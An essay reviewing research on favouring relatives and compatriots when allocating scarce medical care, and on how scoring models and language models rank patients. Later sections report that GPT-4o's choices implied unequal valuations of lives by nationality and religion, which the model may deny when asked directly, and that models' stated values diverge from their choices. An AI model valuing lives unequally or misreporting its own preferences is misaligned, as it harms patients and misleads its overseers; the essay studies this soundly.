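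## Ingroup status: favouring relatives and compatriots

Whether a patient is a relative or a compatriot depends partly on who is choosing, whereas sex, age and past drinking are facts about the patient alone. The same girl can be one doctor's daughter and a stranger to the others. A person can therefore think every patient matters equally and still believe they owe more to some than to others.

The people who counted compatriots and foreigners equally when matching, but then chose the compatriots, may have acted on a duty to their own country, which the matching question did not cover. This possibility makes the gap between stated impartiality and revealed favouritism harder to interpret.

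### Kinship, nationality and residence

Research often uses "ingroup" to cover relatives, fellow citizens and people who live in the same country. Kinship is a tie to a particular person, usually with a history of care, though a cousin can be a stranger. Nationality is a legal status that people share with millions of others, nearly all of whom they will never meet. Residence often determines which health service someone pays for and uses.

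Ties of nationality and residence can conflict. Suppose a Swede moved to Canada 20 years ago, and a Canadian moved to Sweden the same year and has paid Swedish taxes ever since. Someone in Sweden who favours compatriots would help the Swede first, while someone who favours fellow residents would help the Canadian first.

Surveys rarely separate residence from nationality. *Factors impacting effective altruism* describes earlier studies in which people gave more to a charity for children in their own country than to one for children elsewhere. The children in the donors' own country could include recent immigrants, so the donors may have cared about residence, nationality or both. The ventilator survey by Gradwohl and colleagues compared residents with refugees, two groups that may live in the same town but differ in legal status.

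In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) used artificial groups to test how people treat those who only partly belong to their own group. They had 376 people at two German universities roll a die 60 times and allocate tokens to groups by a fixed rule, which participants could break without anyone knowing. Participants broke it in favour of their own group. They gave roughly what the rule prescribed to a group that shared two features with them, one of which was their university, but treated a group that shared only one feature like complete outsiders. If people treat nationality and residence this way, living in the same country may not be enough for them to treat a foreigner as part of their group. However, allocating tokens is very different from providing medical care, and the distinction appeared only in the second half of the experiment.

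### Why people expect parents to take sides

Lange (2022) defines partiality as the special concern people show for themselves and for those with whom they have a special personal relationship. A parent has such a relationship with their child, but most compatriots are strangers to each other.

People think relatives owe each other help. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked Americans to judge characters in short stories. In one story, a man called John helps someone move furniture into his building. The newcomer is either a stranger or a cousin John has not spoken to in years. In other versions, the stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one of them.

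In the first study, with 209 participants, characters who helped a stranger scored 6.27 out of 7 for moral goodness when nobody else needed help, and those who helped a relative scored 6.07. When both needed help, characters who chose the relative scored higher (5.35) than those who chose the stranger (4.91). A later study found that people thought characters who passed over a relative had done less to fulfil their obligations. This would explain both results, because helping a stranger goes beyond what anyone owes unless it means neglecting a relative.

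The judgements changed when the characters had jobs that call for impartiality. In one story, a professor can meet only one of two students who want advice, and one of them is her cousin's daughter. Participants thought better of characters in these jobs who chose the stranger over the relative.

These results help explain why most people say that nationality should not affect a patient's value, yet few expect a parent to be neutral between their child and a stranger. A question about a parent makes people think about what the parent owes the child. In the matching task, people took the role of officials dividing resources between patients they did not know, and most answered as an impartial official would.

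### Shooting victims in an emergency department

A person who is passed over for help with furniture suffers little harm. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, tested whether an impartial role still restrains people when a life is at stake. They asked 431 students at a Californian university to imagine working in an emergency department after a mass shooting. In each case, two patients were in equal and immediate danger, but staff could treat only one immediately, and the other would probably die. The hospital had no guidelines for such cases.

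On scales from 0 to 5, the students rated how much each patient morally deserved to be treated first and how likely they were to choose that patient.

| Pair of patients | Average deservingness | Average likelihood of choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Own teenage daughter / teenage girl they don't know | 4.35 / 3.55 | 4.48 / 2.50 |
| Teenage cousin / teenage girl they don't know | 4.25 / 3.63 | 4.03 / 2.66 |
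| 8-year-old girl / 80-year-old woman | 4.36 / 3.28 | 4.16 / 2.52 |
| Policeman who stopped the attack / attacker | 4.48 / 1.90 | 4.25 / 1.59 |
| Teenage girl / teenage boy, both strangers | 4.05 / 3.85 | 3.38 / 3.21 |
| Man with a home / man who lives on the streets | 3.84 / 3.78 | 3.41 / 3.29 |

The role did not make the students impartial. They favoured their relatives, the child and the policeman on both scales. They were slightly more likely to choose the girl than the boy, but about 68 per cent rated the two equally on both scales. They did not reliably favour the man with a home.

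The daughter's lead over the stranger was 0.80 points for deservingness and 1.98 for the likelihood of being chosen. The policeman's lead was about the same on both scales. One would expect this pattern if many students thought the two girls had similar claims but felt bound to save their own daughter. But loyalty also seems to have affected their view of the patients, because they rated even a cousin as more deserving than a stranger. Navarick and Moreno had expected equal deservingness ratings for relatives and strangers.

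The largest gap was between the policeman and the attacker, who differ in guilt as well as in how they were injured. Navarick and Moreno explain this gap with a model in which people think an outcome is deserved when it matches the action behind it, so that good actions deserve good outcomes. Responsibility for one's own injury cannot be the whole explanation, because the policeman also chose to do something dangerous and received the highest deservingness rating.

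The biases shrank when less was at stake. In another scenario, the students took the role of nurses, and two patients needed help getting to the bathroom at the same time. The one who had to wait might go alone and fall. When both patients wore wristbands for the highest risk of falling, the students no longer favoured the 8-year-old over the 80-year-old, though they still favoured their cousin. When the wristbands showed a moderate risk, they favoured the 80-year-old, by 4.16 to 3.85 for deservingness and 3.73 to 3.39 for likelihood. The cousin's lead on the likelihood scale fell from 1.37 points in the emergency department to 0.75, and her lead in deservingness fell to 0.18, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

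Navarick and Moreno conclude that people are fairer when their preferred patient has less to lose. They describe an older experiment with a similar result, in which people were much more willing to rescue close relatives than distant ones from a burning building, but kinship made far less difference to whether they would run an errand for someone. The reversal for age has a simpler explanation, which is that a fall usually does more harm to an 80-year-old than to an 8-year-old.

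A typing error may explain why the cousin's lead in deservingness disappeared. Students typed their ratings into a box, and the ratings of the stranger are too spread out to all fall between 0 and 5 (their standard deviation is 2.77), so at least one student must have entered a number outside the scale. A single 50 typed instead of a 5 would account for the spread and raise the stranger's average by about 0.11. Without that error, the cousin's lead would be nearly 0.3 points and probably statistically significant. Other ratings in the study show similar signs of stray entries, but a single error would not reverse the main results.

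The students favoured relatives in a role that called for impartiality, while participants in McManus and colleagues' study disapproved of characters who did so. The difference may come from the stakes, as Navarick and Moreno argue. It may also arise because the students were predicting their own choices rather than judging someone else's. Asking people to judge a doctor who treats a cousin first would separate these explanations.

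### The felt duty to one's nation

In *The Duty to Support Nationalistic Policies*, Baron, Ritov and Greene (2013) found that citizens felt a duty to support policies that benefited their nation, even when they thought the consequences would be worse overall, counting outsiders. The citizens also expected to act on this duty rather than choose the better consequences.

Self-interest alone did not seem to explain why participants favoured compatriots. Many said that they should help fellow citizens before others, and this belief was the strongest predictor of the duty they felt. They also thought they owed their nation something in return for what it had done for them. In an experiment with Israeli and Palestinian students, the students' group affected both what they thought was best overall and what they felt obliged to support. The two groups' different views of what was best did not explain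 their different feelings of duty.

This suggests another explanation for the matching experiments. Someone who writes that 100 Swedes and 100 Canadians count equally may be judging the consequences, and then pick the Swedes out of duty. Baron and colleagues studied policies, so they did not test this explanation on patients. But if duty overrides consequences, people should help compatriots even when that means helping fewer patients. When Erlandsson offered a choice between four Americans and six Poles, slightly more than half chose the Poles.

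Some people see favouring compatriots as part of a citizen's duty. Baron (2012), in *The ‘culture of honor’ in citizens’ concepts of their duty as voters*, reports evidence that they think their nation gives them a vote to advance its interests, so using it for outsiders would be a betrayal. Kustov (2020) describes voters who are willing to make sacrifices for others but put fellow citizens first. A survey that treats favouritism towards the nation as self-interest would misdescribe these voters.

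Favouring compatriots is widespread. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree in every country, whether or not their decisions were public. They may have expected compatriots to cooperate in return, but that is not a reason to save one patient instead of another.

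People disagree about whether morality requires loyalty or impartiality. In *“Do the Right Thing” for Whom?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020) grouped 502 Americans by their answers to a few questions and had them divide 100 points between someone in their own group and someone in another. On average, participants gave their own group 62.5 points. They then repeated the task after being told to do what they thought was morally right. The average fell to 57.2, but some participants favoured their own group more. Because the instruction always came in the second round, repetition could have contributed to the change.

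### Lives at home and abroad in wartime

Psychologists have also studied how people value foreign lives in war, where loyalty is especially strong. In experiments published in 2006 and 2008, Pratto, Glasford and a colleague asked people in the United States and Britain about decisions in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A University of Connecticut research group describes the results in *Prejudice & the Moral Scope of Concern*.

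Some participants considered only one country and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Most preferred the certain outcome when lives would be saved and the gamble when lives would be lost, whether the lives were those of compatriots or of people in the enemy country. Others had to weigh lives in one country against lives in the other. Most of them accepted certain deaths among Iraqi civilians to avoid a risk to combatants from their own country, and showed little preference for saving Iraqi lives. Participants treated an allied country's people much like their own. Favouritism therefore became visible when the two groups competed, as it had with Erlandsson's medical projects.

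Pratto and Glasford (2008) also asked people to weigh lives against a material outcome, such as a change in unemployment or the price of fuel. Participants were more willing to accept a worse material outcome when more compatriots' lives were at stake. The number of enemy lives made little difference, even when the enemies were civilians and the compatriots were combatants. Pratto and Glasford call this "ethnocentric indifference to magnitude".

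Being indifferent to how many foreigners die is different from giving each foreign life a fixed, lower weight. A person who counts one enemy life as a tenth of a compatriot's should still care much more about 1,000 enemy deaths than about 100. If people's answers barely change with the number of deaths, no fixed weight can describe those answers. These results come from countries at war, so they do not show that people ignore how many foreigners a hospital could save when the countries involved are at peace.

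### Special obligations and the luck of birth

A special obligation is a duty to particular people that one does not have to everyone. Defenders often base such duties on relationships. Parents take responsibility for a child who depends on them, and the child can reasonably expect to come first with them. Similarly, someone who has promised a neighbour a lift to hospital owes them the lift, but need not think that the neighbour's life is worth more than anyone else's. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, also describes a "projects view", which bases reasons for partiality on the place people have in one's projects.

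Few compatriots have a relationship like that between parent and child, so the case for favouring them usually relies on shared institutions. People who pay for the same health service and obey the same laws take part in a common scheme, and each can claim a fair share of its benefits. Baron's participants gave a reason of this kind when they said they owed their nation something in return. But this argument supports favouring residents more than favouring nationals, since a Canadian who has paid Swedish taxes for 20 years has a stronger claim on the Swedish health service than a Swede who moved away.

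Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, deny that such ties create basic duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, they reason that if a friend's well-being is no more valuable in itself than a stranger's, friendship does not create an extra obligation, and neither does being someone's mother or fellow citizen. A consequentialist can still tell parents to look after their own children, because parents know them best and children do better when a particular person is responsible for them. This reason no longer applies when a parent could clearly do more good for another child.

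Another objection is that nobody chooses their parents or their place of birth. *Families, Friends, and Special Obligations (1998)* asks why a person should owe more to a mother or brother than to anyone else, when they never agreed to the relationship. A defender can answer that people acquire many duties by luck. For example, someone who happens to be the only person near a drowning child has to help. Parents, unlike siblings, have also usually made choices that led to the relationship.

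Luck is a greater problem for favouring compatriots than for favouring relatives. If all parents put their own children first, most children have someone who puts them first, although orphans do not. If all countries put their own citizens first, every citizen may have a government that gives them priority, but some governments can pay for heart surgery and others cannot provide basic medicines. A child born in a poor country is then disadvantaged both by that country's underfunded health service and by richer countries' priorities. Shared institutions can justify giving members some priority, but this does not mean that the members were entitled to such unequal starting points.

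### "One thought too many"

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to asking for a justification at all. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) retells his example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man has "one thought too many" if he stops to consider whether morality permits him to save her, because her being his wife should be reason enough.

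An impartial theorist can reply that a theory may judge the rescue without requiring the husband to think about the theory on the shore. Parents can likewise love their children without calculating whether parental love makes the world better. According to *Integration and authority (2018)*, most contemporary Kantians consider the objection answered, but Williams was less concerned with how people think in emergencies than with how a moral theory can fit into a recognisably human life. On this reading, the reply leaves a difficulty, because the husband's deepest reason for acting would differ from the theory's reason for approving.

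Williams's complaint does not show that love should exclude every other consideration. The philosopher Troy Jollimore thinks the husband's concern for his wife should silence all other concerns, which Raja Halwani finds alarming. If the wife could easily reach a lifebelt and the stranger were a small child, the husband ought to notice. The complaint also gives little support to favouring compatriots, since a rescuer who picks one stranger over another because she is a fellow Swede is not acting out of love.

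### Four roles and the same two patients

How far a special obligation extends depends on the chooser's role. Suppose Elsa, who lives in Stockholm, and Claire, who is visiting from Canada, are both ten years old. They have the same disease and the same prospects, and each needs a dose of a drug to survive.

Elsa's mother has bought one dose with her own money. She may give it to Elsa, and most people would be shocked if she tossed a coin to choose between Elsa and Claire. She can favour Elsa while accepting that Claire's life matters just as much and that Claire's mother would be right to do the same for Claire. Her obligation to Elsa does not entitle her to take a dose that the hospital has set aside for Claire.

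A Swedish taxpayer unrelated to either girl has a weaker reason to favour Elsa. The taxpayer and Elsa's family both help fund the same service, so the taxpayer can reasonably want it to treat her. This reason would still apply if Elsa were a Canadian citizen living in Stockholm. It does not apply to private donations, where the taxpayer has no shared scheme to maintain and may do more good by giving abroad.

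The health minister spends public money on behalf of the people the service covers. She may fund treatment for residents of Sweden before a programme in Canada without valuing Canadians less, because the Canadian minister has a corresponding duty to them. This argument would be much weaker if Claire came from a country without a working health service. The minister's role also forbids her to favour her own relatives, or to rank patients by nationality if the service covers them equally.

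The emergency doctor has one dose for both girls. If the hospital's rules entitle both to emergency care, she should ignore nationality, and since the girls' needs and prospects are equal, she can draw lots. If Elsa is her daughter, the doctor has a parent's obligations as well as a doctor's, and should hand the decision to a colleague. If no colleague can come, many people would understand her saving Elsa. But a hospital could not make that its rule, because it would give the children of staff a priority that Claire could never have.

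## What computer systems take over from human choices

Designers who want a computer system to rank patients can write the rule themselves or estimate it from people's choices. To estimate it, they ask many people to choose between two patients at a time, much as the Moral Machine did with accident victims, and turn the answers into a score for each kind of patient. The scores mainly measure how many people favour each kind of patient, rather than how much they value each life.

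### How choices become scores

1. Give each kind of patient an unknown score.
2. Assume that the chance of choosing one patient over another rises with the difference between their scores.
3. Find the scores that make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible.

The usual formula for the chance is the logistic one. If patient A has score *a* and patient B has score *b*, the chance that someone chooses A is

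P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 80 choose A. The formula gives 80 per cent when A's score is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher than B's, so B could score 0 and A 1.39. Scores of 5 and 6.39 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the difference.

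With three or more patients, the scores have to fit several results at once and usually miss each of them slightly. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 63 per cent of people choose A over B, 72 per cent A over C and 58 per cent B over C. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same formula written with strengths, where each strength is e raised to the power of the score. A's chance of being chosen over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The best-fitting strengths are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict 64, 71 and 59 per cent.

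### What equal numbers leave out

Suppose 90 of 100 people choose one woman over one man with the same disease. The fitted gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. It would be the same whether these 90 people were only breaking a tie or would each let ten men die to save one woman, and asking a million more people the same question would not distinguish the two cases. If all 100 choose the woman, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. A tie-break preference that everybody shares would look like an infinitely strong preference for women.

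Treating the scores as the value of each person becomes a serious mistake when a system compares groups of different sizes. In Erlandsson's experiments, 77.5 per cent of people chose to help six women over six men, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. A designer who took that ratio as the value of each woman relative to each man would predict that 70 per cent of people would choose four women over six men, but only 30.7 per cent did.

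Adding the choice between four and six to the data improves the estimate. If each extra patient changes the gap by the same amount, people would split evenly when the men outnumber the women by about 1.2. But the formula assumes preferences fade smoothly as the numbers diverge. It predicts 55 per cent would choose five women over six men, whereas people who favour women only when the numbers are equal would all choose the men.

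### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues avoided this mistake by using their scores only to break ties. They studied kidney exchanges, which help patients whose friend or relative is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. Software looks for the set of donor swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. For example, a patient with blood group A may have a donor with group B, while two patients with group B each have a donor with group A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, and standard software chooses between them arbitrarily.

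Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should ignore. People listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for general health, and only 18 and 5 for having dependants.

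The researchers kept the three most popular attributes and gave each one two values, which made eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. They could not answer that two patients had an equal claim.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
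| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The researchers also estimated a weight for each attribute instead of each patient. In that version, being 70 multiplies a patient's strength by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (The article's table prints several of these results beside the wrong patients, but the arrangement used here is the only one that fits both the formula and people's choices.) A system that uses the weight for drinking penalises drinkers whether people blamed them or only expected a transplant to help them less.

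The top patient's strength score is more than four times the next patient's. Freedman and colleagues explain that this reflects how rarely people passed over the top patient, and does not mean that saving that patient is four times as important. Because they had never asked people to choose between different numbers of patients, they had the software first find the largest possible number of transplants, then pick the set of that size with the highest total score.

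In 20 simulations of five years each, the new version and the standard software both matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs. The standard software matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, while the new version matched the highest-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked ones. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood group O or the donor has group AB. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore greatly change a patient's chances if ties are common.

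The researchers then replaced the fitted strengths with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order. The results hardly changed, so the order of the patients mattered much more than the size of the gaps. The gaps can still matter in some ties. Suppose the software can help either the top and bottom patients in the table or the second and third. The fitted strengths favour the top and bottom patients by 1.003 to 0.339, but the evenly spaced weights favour the other two by 1.997 to 1.993. People's choices between single patients cannot show which pair they would want the software to help.

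### Language models given the same patients

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and then from further training on how to respond, without anyone fitting explicit patient weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such models with people who had made the same kidney choices in earlier studies: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers presented the work at the FAccT conference in June 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

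In one experiment, each model made 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and repeated the series 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and picked the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less predictable about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to pick the patient with fewer.

The models differed more from people when they had to weigh several traits, as with the eight patients in the table. People generally put age before drinking, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

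Which trait dominated a model's choices could depend on the set-up. The models could normally see their earlier answers, as people can remember theirs. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, picked whoever appeared as Patient A. These results make it risky to say that any of these models has a settled view about drinkers.

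In another set of dilemmas, which researchers designed to divide people, the models often chose the patient most people had passed over. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less to how long the patient had waited.

Each model's answers also varied less than answers did between people. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of their answers, while the eight models with published figures did so in 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. One objection is that a person asked the same question 60 times might also give the same answer each time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the disagreement among the people it serves.

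When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for instance as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as suggesting that people may be indecisive because they do not want to accept agency. Their greater use of the coin flip therefore need not mean that they believe more strongly in equality.

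Further training on human choices somewhat improved the models' predictions. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on later choices by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 per cent of choices predicted correctly, and from 45 to 66 per cent when people could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree did about as well, with 78 and 64 per cent.

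After this training, the models did flip the coin, as undecided people sometimes do, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went beyond choices between single patients and estimated how many lives of one kind a language model treats as equal to one of another. They showed models two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles the logistic one but lets the value of each outcome vary from answer to answer. If outcome x has an average value μx and a variance σx², and y has μy and σy², the chance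 of choosing x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

To obtain exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives *N* and fitted a curve, U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, for each country. Two numbers of lives count as equal if their curves give them the same value. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. The researchers add that the model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

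Because the numbers vary, this method can in principle distinguish a tie-break preference from a stronger one. But the exchange rate also depends on how much the number of lives affects the answers. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and one is higher by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). With *d* at 0.46, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.6, while a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 10. A rate of ten to one can come from a modest preference between countries combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives. Americans and Britons were similarly indifferent to numbers when weighing enemy lives in wartime.

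The wording of the question is another problem. The model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, given two "observations", and was not told that the people in the other option would die. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news, and news of a rescue can imply different things about the world depending on where the rescue happened. A hospital with one kidney and two patients faces a different question, because giving the kidney to one patient means refusing the other.

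### Context and the order of the options

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their results. They translated and rephrased the questions, altered the punctuation and relabelled the options. The values that the models assigned to outcomes remained highly correlated across versions. However, a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, can hide large changes in the ratio between the values of any two.

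In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For the median pair, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with a ratio of 3.68. Rankings changed most within human life, one of the six categories of outcome.

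These rates are not directly comparable with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues measured each outcome's value from "no change" and then divided one value by another, so a rate can become huge when the value they divided by is close to zero. This makes their most extreme results hard to interpret, but it affects the median much less.

In a related experiment on rankings of countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of context and wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. The task in which the question appears therefore clearly matters, but the criticism that wording drives the results is too broad if it means any rephrasing.

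The order of the options can also decide an answer. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering with the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers, which made their fitted values better at predicting other choices.

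Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between pairs of candidates for outcomes such as a promotion, a loan or medical treatment. Most models chose women slightly more often than men, but they also had a marked tendency to choose whoever came first. Averaging removes this order effect from a study, but not from the decision of a hospital that asks the question only once. Always picking the first of two equal patients amounts to a lottery if the list is in random order, but if the list is alphabetical, it favours patients called Adams over patients called Young.

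Rozado also describes an earlier hiring study in which models favoured CVs with women's names when comparing two CVs, but rated women and men about equally when given one CV at a time. People showed the same pattern when judging medical projects for women and men.

### Stated principles and choices

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the choices it makes in concrete scenarios. By these definitions, the choices between lives are revealed preferences, although Mazeika and colleagues describe their own method as mainly a stated-preference one.

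A model's stated values can differ widely from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked the values of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two ways, by the models' stated priorities and by their choices in a set of dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Both models placed privacy 14th when asked about their values but first in their choices. The choices were also more consistent across contexts than the stated values were across differently worded questions. Asking a model for its principles is therefore a poor way to predict what it will choose. These dilemmas did not concern scarce treatment, so the gap may be a different size when a model chooses between patients.

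Part of the gap between a model's stated impartiality and its choices may come from forcing it to choose, as it does with people. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models the same kind of dilemmas but let them answer that both actions were equal or that it depended. It left these answers out of the rankings and reported their frequency separately. Both figures are needed to show how often a model favours one group. Suppose a model treats women and men as equal in 90 of 100 cases and picks the woman in nine of the other ten. A ranking based on those ten would suggest a strong preference for women, although the model favoured them in only 9 per cent of all cases.

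Letting a model give a neutral answer does not necessarily remove the preference from its other answers. In tests for social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted the balance of models' definite answers by more than five percentage points. A model that often declines to choose may still favour the same group whenever it does choose, so its refusals are not good evidence of impartiality.

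Hardly any of this research gives the model's choice real consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is an exception, because it required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences and favoured questions that involved explaining a concept or solving a technical problem. Choosing a task is very different from choosing which patient to help, and a comparable test of helping dilemmas would need a model whose answers affected who received help.

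## Which of a person's judgements a system should follow

Suppose a transplant doctor called Maria wants software to choose between patients on her behalf. When asked to fill in a number to make two options equally good, she writes that treating 100 men is as good as treating 100 women. If she has to pick one group, she picks the women, but if she is allowed to draw lots, she does that instead. Many people in the experiments would probably give all three answers.

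These answers are consistent, because Maria may pick the women only when she cannot draw lots. But which answer the software's designer uses greatly affects who gets treated. Suppose the hospital faces 1,000 ties, each between a woman and a man who need the same treatment. Software that copies her forced choice treats 1,000 women and no men, while software that draws lots treats about 500 of each. If the hospital can treat either 100 women or 101 men, her matching answer favours the men, and neither of her other answers settles which group to treat.

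Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised economists for expecting a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Sen suggested that people also rank these orderings. A smoker may prefer to smoke and still wish to have a non-smoker's preferences. Maria may likewise favour women when choosing whom to help and wish that she did not.

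### Following her choices

The case for copying Maria's forced choice runs as follows.

1. A system that acts for someone should act on what that person really cares about.
2. People show what they care about by what they choose, because anyone can say that all patients count equally.
3. When Maria has to choose, she picks the women.
4. The system should therefore pick the women.

Choices deserve this trust when people give something up to make them. A donor who praises equality but gives only to women's charities has revealed a preference. Maria gave up no money or lives to help the women, since the patients were imaginary. If statements don't count as evidence because people give up nothing to make them, her choice doesn't count either.

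Drawing lots is also a choice, so someone who thinks choices reveal what Maria cares about has to explain why her choice from two options should count for more than her choice from three. The choice from three seems the better guide, since she could have picked either woman and preferred to draw lots.

Maria may draw lots to avoid responsibility. Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, gives this as one reason why people's choices can misrepresent their preferences. A designer could check by offering her a lottery between patients who differ in ways she considers important, such as their chance of survival. If she draws lots there too, she may be avoiding the decision, but if she does so only when the patients differ in nothing but sex, she more likely thinks that sex should not decide.

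### Following her stated principles

A designer could instead start from what Maria says about patients in general.

1. The software will apply the same rule to every patient, so it needs a judgement that Maria would accept as a rule for everyone.
2. Maria accepts the rule that women and men count equally, but not the rule that women come first.
3. The software should therefore give women and men equal weight, whatever she picks in a forced choice.

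The economist John Harsanyi's distinction between personal and moral preferences supports the first step. He used these terms in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), having called them subjective and ethical preferences in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and usually give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and guide a person's thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments when they force themselves to be impartial.

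To find their moral preference between two rules, people can ask which rule they would rather live under if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. A rational person would then choose the rule with the highest average utility,

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n people affected.

Suppose being treated is worth 1 to each patient and going without is worth 0. If the hospital must choose between four women and six men, treating the women gives the ten patients an average of 0.4 and treating the men gives 0.6. Harsanyi's test therefore rules out helping fewer people in order to favour women. It does not settle the 1,000 ties, because half the patients get treated whether the software always picks the woman or draws lots, so the average is 0.5 either way. A small additional effect, such as men's anxiety about always coming second, would give the lottery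 the higher average.

Harsanyi's theory also has trouble explaining why Maria prefers to draw lots. It requires moral preferences to follow expected-utility theory, which values a lottery at the average of its possible results. If saving the woman and saving the man are equally good, tossing a coin is exactly as good as saving either one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that giving both people a chance can be better than choosing one of them. Maria could defend her preference with Broome's argument that a lottery is fairer, but then she has to count fairness in addition to the patients' utilities.

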